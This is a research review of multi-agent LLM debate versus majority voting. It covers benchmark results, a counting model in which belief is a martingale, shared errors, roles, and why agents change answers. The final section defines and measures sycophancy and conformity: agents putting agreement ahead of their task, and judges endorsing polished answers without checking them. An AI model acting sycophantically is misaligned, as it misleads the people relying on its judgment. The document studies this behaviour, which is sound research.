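*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much discussion adds to a vote over the agents' initial answers. Each group had five agents running the same small model, either Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The seven benchmarks included arithmetic, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and the professional medicine and formal logic sections of MMLU. The other two were HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and HH-RLHF, where it picks which of two responses people preferred as more helpful or less harmful.

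| Average accuracy (%) | One agent | Vote, no debate | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

The vote raised Llama's accuracy by 10.4 points over a single agent. Two rounds of discussion then lowered it by 3.1 points, even though the debate used more computation, with 15 responses per question instead of the vote's five.

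With Qwen, the vote's average lead came entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks. It scored 99% on arithmetic, against 76% for the two-round debate, and 94.0% on GSM8K, against 88.7%. On the other five benchmarks, debate tied or beat the vote, by 1.3 points on average. With Llama, the vote led on five of the seven benchmarks.

The GSM8K result also depends on how a program finds the final answer in each response. With the method that Du and colleagues used, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, the vote won. The older method marked many correct answers wrong, so some of the early gains from debate may have come from tidier formatting. The new format may not have solved the problem everywhere. A single Qwen2.5-32B agent scored 75.7% on GSM8K, well below the 87.1% of the much smaller 7B model, which is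 hard to explain unless the scoring still missed correct answers.

Debate and voting mostly had similar accuracy even with bigger models or personas. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within a point of the vote on each of four benchmarks. With personas such as a doctor and a psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on medicine, compared with 82.4% for the vote, but with a different set of personas, debate scored 80.3% on GSM8K, compared with 93.7% for the vote. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a separate evaluation, is consistent with the idea that the number of attempts matters more than the discussion. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy on MATH from 53.4% to 56.6%, while extra rounds did not consistently improve accuracy.

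### A model of debate as counting

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts as its parameters, then uses the probabilities to draw one answer. Overall, the chance of giving an answer is its count divided by the total of all the counts. In a debate round, the agent updates its counts using only the group's latest answers, including its own, and not the arguments for them. Each answer adds one to the matching count.

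Let S be the total of an agent's counts and p the share on the correct answer, which is its belief in that answer. The agent reads n answers. If each of them is correct with probability p, then on average np of them are correct, and

expected new belief = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. In this model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, so debate can strengthen or weaken it but doesn't change it on average.

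Suppose five agents debate a question with two possible answers. Each agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. After the first exchange, its new belief depends on how many of the five answers were right.

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
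| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.6. A majority vote over the same five answers is right whenever at least three are right, which happens 68.3% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy by 8.3 points, even though the answers don't improve the individual agents' beliefs on average.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this result with a rival theory in which a group with a correct response has higher expected accuracy in the next round than a group with none. The two can be reconciled, because a correct answer can help the agents that read it without making debate helpful on average. In the table, an agent's belief starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.4 when one of the five answers is right, but it would fall to 0.3 if none were.

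### What debate does to the vote

After the exchange, all five agents hold the same belief, because they have all added the same five answers to the same counts. If each agent then draws a new answer and the group votes again, the second vote is right 66.7% of the time, averaged over the rows of the table, which is slightly less often than the first. The individual agents are as accurate as before, but a run of wrong answers in round zero now affects all of them.

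The loss is larger if debate ends in unanimity. When all five agents give the same answer, the group is right as often as any one of its members. If individual accuracy is still 60%, the group's accuracy is also 60%, and voting adds nothing because there are no longer five independent answers to combine.

Unanimity doesn't have to do this much harm. If every agent adopted the initial majority's answer, both the group and each agent would be right 68.3% of the time. Individual accuracy would rise by 8.3 points without any agent weighing an argument. A rise in individual accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the discussion was worthwhile.

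| State of the five agents | Individual accuracy (%) | Accuracy of a vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 60.0 | 68.3 |
| After one round of counting | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Unanimous, individual accuracy unchanged | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Unanimous, all copying the initial majority | 68.3 | 68.3 |

Real debates seem to fall closest to the last row. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same small model, testing Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B separately. In the control, agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' correctness, three agents are worth 3 / (1 + 2ρ) independent voters. On questions where the agents disagreed at the start, the three were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, depending on the model, compared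 with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone.

After three rounds, debate was 1.2 points more accurate than the initial vote on two of the models and 0.5 points more accurate on Llama, where the difference could be chance. When a group split two to one at the start and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, so these groups mostly reached the same answer as a vote before the debate would have.

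### How many voters it takes

Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a vote succeeds. With K possible answers, N voters and a gap of Δ between the belief in the right answer and the belief in the most likely wrong one, the vote is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), provided that N > K/Δ²

In the example, K is 2 and Δ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the condition requires more than 50 agents. Few debates use that many, and the theorem doesn't apply to a vote among five.

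The appendix has another version for small groups. It holds for any number of agents N, as long as the belief p in the right answer is above one half, and guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For five agents with a belief of 0.6, the guaranteed rate is 9.5%, which is correct but of little use when a direct calculation gives 68.3%. The small-group version does show that the argument for voting doesn't depend on having dozens of agents.

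Both versions assume that the right answer is the most likely one. If each agent's belief in the right answer were 0.4 instead of 0.6, a vote of five would be right only 31.7% of the time, less often than a single agent answering alone.

### Accuracy from round to round

If belief is a martingale, the agents' average accuracy should stay about the same from one round to the next. Choi and colleagues plotted it over five rounds and describe the curves as essentially flat. This is a fair description of Qwen's results on most benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, for example, average accuracy went from 82.3% to 83.4%, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

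Accuracy probably changed more before the curves begin than it did along them. A Qwen agent working alone scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the first point on the arithmetic curve is 54.0%. On GSM8K the figures are 87.1% and 77.4%. The first point can hardly represent the initial answers, since a vote among five agents averaging 54% would be very unlikely to be right 99% of the time. It most likely shows accuracy after the first exchange, in which case that exchange made the agents much less accurate at mathematics. The counting model does not explain this drop. The agents may have skipped their own working once they had other solutions to comment on, or they may have run out of space, because the experiment limited each response to 512 tokens.

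Even a perfectly flat curve would be weak evidence for the model. It could also come from agents that never changed their minds, or from agents that became more accurate on easy questions and less accurate on hard ones, if the two effects cancelled. The theorem concerns the expected change on each question, which a benchmark average can't show.

### Whether agents weigh arguments

Agents respond to their peers' reasoning as well as to how many peers give each answer. Batra and colleagues showed agents either their peers' final answers without the reasoning or the reasoning without the line stating the answer, and measured how far each shifted an agent towards a disagreeing peer's answer. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect on Qwen3.5-9B and 60% on Gemma.

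This contradicts the model as written but doesn't refute its conclusion. If agents give more weight to answers they find persuasive, the expected belief stays at 0.6 and the martingale holds, as long as persuasiveness is unrelated to correctness. In the five-agent example, if every right answer counted double, one round would raise individual accuracy from 60% to 68.3%, and a vote afterwards would be right 78.7% of the time. A modest preference for good arguments would make debate clearly better than voting, so the small gains in practice suggest that the preference is weak or that something else cancels it.

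Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured the preference directly. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again under three conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Hao and colleagues then compared how often agents switched from a wrong answer to the right one, when at least one peer had it, with how often they switched from the right answer to a wrong one. They adjusted for how many peers already agreed with the agent.

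When shown only answers, agents switched from wrong to right about 33% of the time and from right to wrong about 24% of the time. When they were also shown the reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. Switches to the right answer were therefore more frequent by eight or nine points, but the reasoning didn't widen that gap, because it made agents more willing to change in both directions. The gap may exist because agents hold wrong answers less firmly than right ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) includes a proof that belief in the right answer rises on average when agents' stated confidence correlates with correctness and other agents take that confidence into account.

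The changes in accuracy on the disputed questions were consistent with agents joining a majority. Individual accuracy on these questions was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read one another's full reasoning. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 76.22% of the time before any revision and 77.35% after either kind. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens.

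Hao and colleagues also controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. With none, the agent was right 5.6% of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. In the counting model, each additional correct peer would add the same amount. GPT-4o's accuracy instead rose most when the right answer tied with the wrong one, so it was responding more to which answer was ahead than to how many peers gave each answer.

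A much larger experiment provides evidence against the claim that debate adds little. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro across 14 models, with three copies of one model in each debate. The debates corrected 804 wrong initial majority answers and lost 251 right ones. By that count, debate gained about eight percentage points over the initial vote.

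Some of those corrections may have come from breaking ties. Three agents choosing among up to ten options can easily give three different answers, in which case the scoring rule took the first in alphabetical order. In the part of the data that Li and colleagues released in full, about 10% of the majority decisions were ties. A vote over more answers would also have broken many of them without discussion. But in a follow-up with reasoning models, agents that revised in private ended with fewer correct answers than agents that debated, so extra attempts alone don't explain the whole gain.

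The models in that experiment also differed widely in how often they lost correct majorities. The DeepSeek model never lost one, while one Qwen model lost 47.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama lost correct majorities four times as often. Debate can therefore help some models and harm others even when the average drift is zero.

### Whether peers are as accurate as oneself

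The derivation also assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the agents it reads are on average. This holds when all agents run the same model and read everyone's answers, because they then start with equal beliefs and make identical updates. It can fail when agents read only some of their peers. In an example from Choi and colleagues, three agents stand in a line, each reading its neighbours and itself, and all start with one count for the right answer and one for the wrong. If only the first agent answers correctly, their beliefs in the right answer become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief, 0.40, is then slightly above the group's average of 0.38. In tests on formal logic with agents arranged in a ring, average accuracy still changed by less than three points from one round to the next.

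In a mixed group, the weaker agents should improve and the stronger ones get worse. Suppose one agent has counts of 4 right and 1 wrong, another has 2 right and 3 wrong, and each reads both answers. The first agent's expected belief in the right answer falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and the second's rises from 0.40 to 0.46, so their average stays at 0.60. Choi and colleagues prove that this average is a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all agents have the same total count, which represents how firmly an agent holds its belief. If the stronger agent held its belief more firmly, the plain average would rise.

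In the counting model, an agent's own opinion has no further influence on it after the first answer. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) looked for such an influence in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. Three agents arranged in a ring diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and reported probabilities for their top candidates. Each then read one neighbour's response and updated its own, for five rounds. The experiment covered ten cases and three models, with 90 runs in all.

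In the standard mathematical models of opinion, an agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours, so nobody's probability can go above the highest or below the lowest that anyone held at the start. In one COVID case, however, Llama 3.1 70B agents raised the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.60 to 0.93, above every starting value. To account for such cases, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a hidden anchor b, an opinion of its own that keeps attracting it:

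new opinion = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x)

Here x is the agent's current opinion, y is its neighbour's, and α and β set the strength of the two pulls. With invented values of x = 0.60, y = 0.50, b = 0.95, α = 0.30 and β = 0.34, the neighbour pulls the agent down by 0.03 and the anchor pulls it up by 0.12. The agent's new opinion is 0.69, which is higher than either agent's starting opinion.

The value for the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above the initial range in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Random variation alone would produce some of these cases, because the measure takes the highest value that any agent reached in any later round. With a threshold of 0.02, all three models passed it in about 75% of runs. A stricter test is whether anchors estimated from some runs predict the changes in another. They did so convincingly only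 for Llama, where they explained 44% of the variation, compared with about 5% for statistical models without a free anchor.

Belief can move outside the initial range without contradicting the martingale. In the counting example, it also rises above its starting value when four or five answers happen to be right. But a steady pull towards a private opinion makes the next change predictable, which a martingale rules out. The result is evidence of such a pull in one model on one task, but not evidence that the pull improves answers. Llama, which had the clearest anchors, reached the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models. An anchor helps only if the private opinion is right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) builds on this point by adding an agent's private critique of the discussion to its counts, and proposes training agents so that the critique leans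 towards the truth.

Open-ended tasks fall outside the theorem for another reason. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that a story has no fixed list of possible answers to count, and that its quality is a matter of degree. Debate might therefore improve the writing, but the lack of an applicable proof is no reason to expect it to.

### Attempts to tilt the debate

If debate fails to help because right and wrong answers spread equally well, a rule that favours right answers should improve the results. Choi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to test two rules that take the majority as a guide. Under the "Conformist" rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the "Follower" rule, an agent adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability and otherwise generates a new one.

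With two debate rounds, either rule raised average accuracy from plain debate's 73.3% to 76.3%, still short of the 76.9% that voting achieved without any discussion. (Plain debate scored 73.8% in the main comparison because the paper has two different scores for formal logic.) Most of the improvement came from arithmetic, where the Follower rule brought accuracy back up from 76% to about 92%, compared with 99% for voting. The rules helped mainly by making debate less likely to overturn the initial majority. If the Follower probability were 100%, every agent would adopt the initial majority's answer in the first round, and the result would be the same as the vote.

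To estimate how much a better rule could gain, Choi and colleagues also ran a version that uses the answer key. Once an agent gives the correct answer, this version locks it in for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers continue to revise. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9%, six points above the vote. On formal logic it was 68.3%, compared with 54.0% for the vote. Nobody could use this rule in practice, since it requires knowing the answers. The six-point gain probably overstates what better arguments could achieve, because the rule also locks in lucky guesses, and five agents revising for five rounds have many chances to guess.

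## When agents have different information or different errors

Most of the debates so far involved copies of one model reading the same question. Agents that differ could contribute more, but researchers use "diversity" for three separate things. Agents can hold different evidence, as when one has the purchase order and another the delivery note, so that the group has more facts than any one member. They can run different models, which may have learned different things in training and make different mistakes, so one can catch what another misses. Or they can run the same model in different assigned roles, such as advocate and sceptic. Roles supply no new facts or abilities, but they may lead a model to examine something it would otherwise skip.

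### When every agent reads the same prompt

If every agent sees the same prompt, their messages add no information about the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this redundancy argument as follows. Let Y be the correct answer, C the context that all agents share, X₁ to Xₖ the evidence that each agent holds privately, and H the transcript of the debate. Write I(Y; H | C) for how much H reveals about Y to a reader who already has C. Agents write their messages from C, their private evidence and random sampling, so

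I(Y; H | C) ≤ I(Y; X₁, …, Xₖ | C)

If the agents have no private evidence that bears on the answer, the right-hand side is zero and so is the left, however long they talk.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves a related result by comparing two situations that look identical to every agent. If the agents choose their messages by fixed rules, they write the same first messages in both, so they also write the same replies and give the same final answer. If the two situations call for different answers, the group must get one of them wrong. Adding roles, rounds or tokens cannot prevent this error, but a new observation can, for example from looking something up.

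Both results, like Tran and Kiela's theorem, concern information rather than computation, so a peer's solution can still help by prompting an agent to redo a step.

### One bit each

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives the opposite case, in which communication is essential. Three agents each hold one random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and must report whether the number of ones is odd. If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, there are two ones and the answer is no. An agent that knows only its own bit has a 50% chance of being right. Learning a second bit doesn't improve that chance, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so an agent needs all three bits to do better than guessing.

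If the agents don't communicate, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, and so does a majority vote over any number of independent samples. After one debate round in which each agent states its bit, all three answer correctly every time.

The example also shows how much depends on each message. If one agent misreports its bit and the other two believe it, both will get the wrong answer and outvote the agent that made the mistake. If the agents exchange their estimates instead of their bits, all three report 50% and nobody learns anything.

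### Split evidence in practice

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested Llama 3.1 8B on a "hidden profile", a type of task psychologists have long used to study human groups. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. Every agent saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. Another six criteria favoured the right candidate, but each agent saw only two of them. An agent on its own would tend to pick the decoy, but a group that pooled its evidence could find the right candidate.

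| Method, 200 questions | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five agents with split evidence | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Random guess | 25.0 | – |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |

Debate beat the vote but used about six times as many tokens. A larger vote, over 30 answers, used nearly as many tokens as the debate and scored only 1.0%. Voting favors the most common answer, which here was the decoy, at 78.7% of the initial answers.

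But debate also scored below random guessing and below the control in which agents read messages about other questions. When an agent and its four peers had all named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time in the control. The irrelevant messages apparently led agents to abandon the decoy without pointing them to the right candidate. The control is imperfect because the same four names appear in every question and it used 48% more tokens. Even so, debate's lead over the vote is not evidence that the agents learned from one another's clues.

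Incomplete disclosure is part of the explanation. All five agents mentioned both of their private criteria on only 6% of the questions. If the ten disclosures had been independent, the figure would have been 0.9%, which implies that agents mentioned each criterion about 62% of the time. They therefore mentioned most of their criteria, but seldom all of them. The 6% probably understates how often the group shared all the evidence, because there were only six different criteria and some were given to more than one agent. In a smaller trial, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 100% with full evidence and 0% with split evidence. Private reasoning made up 94% of the text it wrote.

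### Why having the evidence in the group is not enough

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three ways a group can fail to use evidence its members hold. The message format can leave out something essential, the sender can pick the wrong facts, or the reader can misuse the right ones.

Sometimes agents can fully combine their evidence by sharing only their probabilities. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, and three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Two sensors signal a fault and one does not, so the agents report a 70%, 70% and 30% chance of a fault, or odds of 7/3, 7/3 and 3/7. Multiplying these gives odds of 7/3, or a 70% chance, which is what someone who saw all three readings would conclude.

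Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly reports a 50% chance that the two match. Combining those reports doesn't show whether they match, although the two facts together would. Chu and Shen tested an extended version that also involved capacity and temperature limits. Combining the probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the facts gave it in all 60. Their two Qwen3.5 models had reported exactly correct probabilities, so better estimates would not have helped.

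The other two failures appeared when one agent held a table and another knew which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens in total, the Qwen models were right in all 100 cases when the second agent could start by asking for the entry, and in 74 when the first agent had to send what it could without knowing the question. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, gained nothing from the chance to ask, because it left the question out of its message in 32 of 50 cases. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model misread a compressed table of 1,024 entries in three of 25 cases even when it received the table in full. It got all 25 right when it had eight times as much room to reason.

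*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of access to evidence in a larger set of debates. Groups of three to seven open-weight models answered questions that require several linked facts. In the first condition, the agents saw only the question. In the second, they had roles, and only some roles, such as an "evidence reader", could see the supporting text. In the third, agents worked with the supporting text or search tool output. The figures below are averages over four line-ups of models.

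| Accuracy (%) | Question only | Roles, some agents see the text | Text or tools, no roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.5 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| MuSiQue | 15.3 | 40.5 | 51.0 |

Groups in which only some agents could read the text did far better than groups without it. On HotpotQA they came close to groups in which every agent could read it, but on MuSiQue, the harder set, they stayed more than ten points behind. Some of the evidence evidently didn't get from the agents who had it into the final answer. The comparison didn't include one agent working alone with the same text, so it shows that evidence matters but not that debate is a good way to use it.

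### Agents that share a mistake

Debate relies on at least one agent noticing an error. Suppose each agent is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three agents is right 78% of the time, and a vote of fifteen is right 95% of the time. Now suppose a shared misconception makes every agent wrong on 20% of the questions, and each is independently right on 87.5% of the rest, again 70% overall. A vote of three is then right 77% of the time, but adding more agents can't raise accuracy above 80%. On the questions the misconception affects, the agents agree from the start, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation of its wrong answer.

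*ReConcile* (2023) illustrates this with several copies of ChatGPT debating whether the tongue is part of a creature's head. The first answer was no, on the grounds that the tongue is in the mouth while the head contains the brain, eyes, ears and nose. Every copy kept to that answer throughout.

In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu show theoretically that when agents have similar capabilities or give similar responses, debate can become static and converge to the majority opinion. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) summarises the result as showing that a majority with a shared misconception can suppress a correct minority. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) traces the problem to similar architectures and correlated training data. It proposes varying the internal concepts that one model draws on, and reports that this matches or outperforms debate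 among copies of a model while using a fraction of the computation.

The shared error can start small. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a 2026 conference paper, uses models from physics to predict that the whole group settles into a collective bias once the agents' tendency to conform passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and the randomness of their answers.

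Pitre and colleagues found signs of the same process in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 62% of them, the agents kept a mistaken framing even after a correction or competing view appeared, and in 60% they agreed too early. They labelled only 8% of successful debates as having a persistent wrong framing. However, the language model that labelled the failed debates knew they had failed, while the successful debates were labelled without knowledge of the outcome. This difference may explain part of the gap.

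### Whether mixing models helps

Mixing models does not fully remove shared errors, because models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one collection of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, according to the summary in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026).

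Pavlíček and colleagues measured the overlap themselves on 300 claims that models had to check against supplied evidence. Two accurate models are often right together whether or not they share any weakness, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. κ is zero when their errors coincide no more than chance predicts, and one when they fail on exactly the same claims. Between Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, κ was 0.78, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Between the 27B and 9B versions of Qwen, κ was 0.52. Here, the larger Qwen model's errors overlapped less with those of a smaller model from the same family than with those of a model from another company.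 Much of the overlap between the two large models arose because both tended to avoid reaching a verdict, so the ranking could differ on another task.

Even when mixing models makes their errors less alike, the group may not benefit. In an exploratory test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between agents' correctness by 0.175 but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points. Pitre and colleagues suggest that teams running a single model share blind spots, but they tested single-model and mixed teams on different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. Qian ran debates with both a same-family and a mixed-family committee of 2026 models, but on opinion questions, which can't show whether mixing reduces errors.

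A mixed team also has a tougher standard to meet than a team of copies, because one member may be better than the rest. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than letting the strongest agent answer alone. Discussion could close the gap if the weaker agents recognised the better argument. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of language models fall short of their best member. Beating the members' average is therefore a poor reason to use a mixed team if its operator already knows which model is strongest.

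### Roles compared with votes and larger models

The argument for assigning roles is that an instruction changes which answers a model is likely to give. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, point out that repeated samples from one prompt come from much the same distribution, so they may agree because of the model's biases and not because the answer is correct. A model instructed to oppose an answer can produce coherent objections that it would rarely produce without that instruction. Chang and Chang offer no experiment testing this, and an unlikely answer isn't necessarily a good one.

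Giving agents personas or roles has had small or negative measured effects. Personas lowered accuracy in the 23-model study. Pitre and colleagues found no detectable effect of roles on how often debates failed. Groups averaged 61.5% on ethics questions with and without roles, which included a deontologist and a consequentialist.

Pavlíček and colleagues directly compared assigning roles with other ways of using computation, giving every procedure the same evidence. In their role procedure, an advocate and a challenger each quote passages that support or contradict the claim. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows, without knowing how the agent who proposed it interpreted it, and a program derives the verdict. The agents never revise their answers, so this is a division of labour rather than a debate in the usual sense.

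| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 18,678 |
| Role procedure, 9B in every role | 164 | 17,244 |
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 3,824 |

For a similar number of tokens, the vote was right on 32 more claims than the role procedure, mainly because the role procedure reached no verdict on 132 claims. When it did reach one, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single judge. Using the role procedure's verdict when it reached one, and the single judge's otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts, practically the same as the vote.

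The larger judge also made errors by declining to decide. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the crime and the sentence without naming the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while the 27B model answered that there was not enough information. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt on the 9B model and switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about larger models in general.

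The auditor was the only role with much influence on the outcome. Hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. Replacement helped most when the auditor and the judge made different errors. With 27B models proposing and the 9B model auditing, replacement raised the 27B judge's correct verdicts from 156 to 186. The 9B judge had also reached 186 alone, in a single call.

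## Why agents change their answers

Debate can only affect a group's answer if some agents change theirs. These changes are easy to count but harder to explain, because an agent may have followed a good argument, joined a majority, or answered differently only because it was asked again.

### Kinds of change

Correction and subversion describe the outcome of a change in answer, while conformity and sycophancy describe the reason for it. An agent conforms when it follows a peer regardless of the peer's arguments. It is sycophantic when it puts agreement ahead of its job in the debate, which is roughly the definition in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025).

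These categories overlap. If an agent drops a wrong answer only because three peers hold the right one, its change is both conformity and correction. An agent can also be sycophantic without changing its answer, for example by praising an argument it then ignores. A judge can be sycophantic too, by endorsing the more polished of two answers without checking it.

Conforming to the majority can make an agent more accurate. Suppose three agents each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and two of them disagree with the third. The chance that the pair is right and the third is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. In such cases, the third agent will be right 60% of the time if it switches and 40% if it doesn't, even if it reads none of the others' reasoning. If one member of the pair had copied the other,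 switching and staying would be equally likely to give the right answer.

A model can also change its answer without reading anything new. Hao and colleagues tested this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. When they asked each question three times in identical words, two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. When they gave the model a fixed earlier answer and asked it to answer again, it changed the answer 8.8% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when they explicitly asked it to reconsider. Since every debate round asks for a fresh answer, some of the changes during a debate are not caused by the other agents.

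### When a round lowers accuracy

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for the combined effect of corrections and subversions. Suppose that in one round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents was right before the round, then on average

new accuracy = p + (1 − p)a − pb

Accuracy falls when the subversions, pb, outnumber the corrections, (1 − p)a. This happens when p is greater than a/(a + b).

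If 30% of wrong agents switch to the right answer in each round (a = 0.3) and 10% of right agents switch to a wrong one (b = 0.1), gains and losses balance at an accuracy of 0.3/0.4, or 75%. A group at 60% gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 points from corrections and loses 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 points to subversions, so it rises to 66%. A group at 85% gains 4.5 points and loses 8.5, so it falls to 81%. In the second group, a wrong agent is still three times as likely to change as a right one, but right agents outnumber wrong ones by almost six to one. If the rates stay the same, further rounds bring both groups closer to 75%.

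The formula assumes that a and b don't depend on how many peers are right, but a wrong agent with four right peers is more likely to be corrected than one with none. Suppose instead that on a given question a is 0.4 times the share of agents that are right, and b is 0.4 times the share that are wrong. Corrections and subversions then cancel exactly at every level of accuracy, as in the martingale argument of Choi and colleagues.

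If agents favour majorities more strongly, the prediction for accurate groups reverses. If a is 0.4p² and b is 0.4(1 − p)², a group in which 85% are right on a question rises to 88.6%, while one in which 40% are right falls to 38.1%. GPT-4o behaved more like this when Hao and colleagues controlled the number of right peers, since its accuracy jumped once as many peers gave the right answer as the wrong one. The formula with constant rates is therefore better for describing a debate that has already happened than for predicting one with a different mix of answers.

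### Changes that happen without peers

Measuring how many changes peers cause requires knowing how often agents would change their answers alone. Hao and colleagues tested this in their MMLU-Pro experiment, using the 5,200 answers that GPT-4o agents gave to 1,040 disputed questions. Agents changed 37.0% of these answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Most of the changes in an ordinary debate could therefore have occurred without any input from peers.

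Hao and colleagues count a change as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw what its peers had chosen. Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, 29.3% met this definition. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer under both conditions but switched to a peer's answer after reading its peers' reasoning.

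| When the answer changed | Corrections | Subversions | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Corrections outnumbered subversions by 275 when agents reconsidered alone, but by only 54 in cases of strict conformity. Among changes that occurred only when agents saw the reasoning, subversions slightly outnumbered corrections. This last group includes only agents that had already kept their answers twice, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is harmful overall. Across all 5,200 answers, accuracy was 1.4 points higher when agents saw the reasoning than when they saw answers alone.

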